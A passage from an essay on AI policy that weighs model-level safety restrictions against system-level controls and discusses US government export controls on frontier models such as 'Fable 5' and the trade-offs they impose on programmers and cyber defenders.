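Narayanan and Kapoor also make a concession in a footnote that weakens the case against model-level restrictions. A model can't verify whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, so it can refuse non-consensual images only by refusing all of them. They accept that this is worthwhile, because refusing all nudes does much less harm than refusing all emails. Missing context therefore makes a restriction broad, but it can still be justified if few innocent people need what it blocks. Relatively few people need a working browser exploit, and many of them could apply for verified access, whereas nearly every programmer needs help with debugging.

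In a 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. A law teacher commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology notes that governments regulate planes and drugs as products even though people can misuse both. The comparison is limited because, as the teacher acknowledges, those rules mostly protect people during ordinary use.

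The missing context can also support a stricter policy than Narayanan and Kapoor want. If a model can't identify who is asking, and people keep finding ways past its classifiers, a government that considers the model's abilities too dangerous for general use may have to control who gets access to the model. With open weights, access can only be controlled before release, because the developer can't make people who download the weights run a classifier. Anthropic controlled access to a whole model when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It objected to the June controls, but said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair legal process.

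Nobody has shown how to remove hacking skill from a leading model without losing much of its programming ability, so banning the model to block its exploits also takes away its debugging, testing and code review. The June controls took these away from everyone who used Fable, including people whose work had never triggered a classifier. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had advised on the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions, saw the controls as repeating the earlier mistake. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Moussouris), she argued that they harmed defense without impeding attackers. The approved list of 26 June was less blunt because it returned Mythos 5 to some defenders, but it did nothing for programmers who only wanted Fable.

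A control on a whole model also needs conditions for ending it. If its purpose is to keep a rare ability from attackers, it should lapse once they can get the same ability from a model that anyone can download. The members of Congress asked Lutnick under what criteria the department would lift the June controls. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of leading models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".
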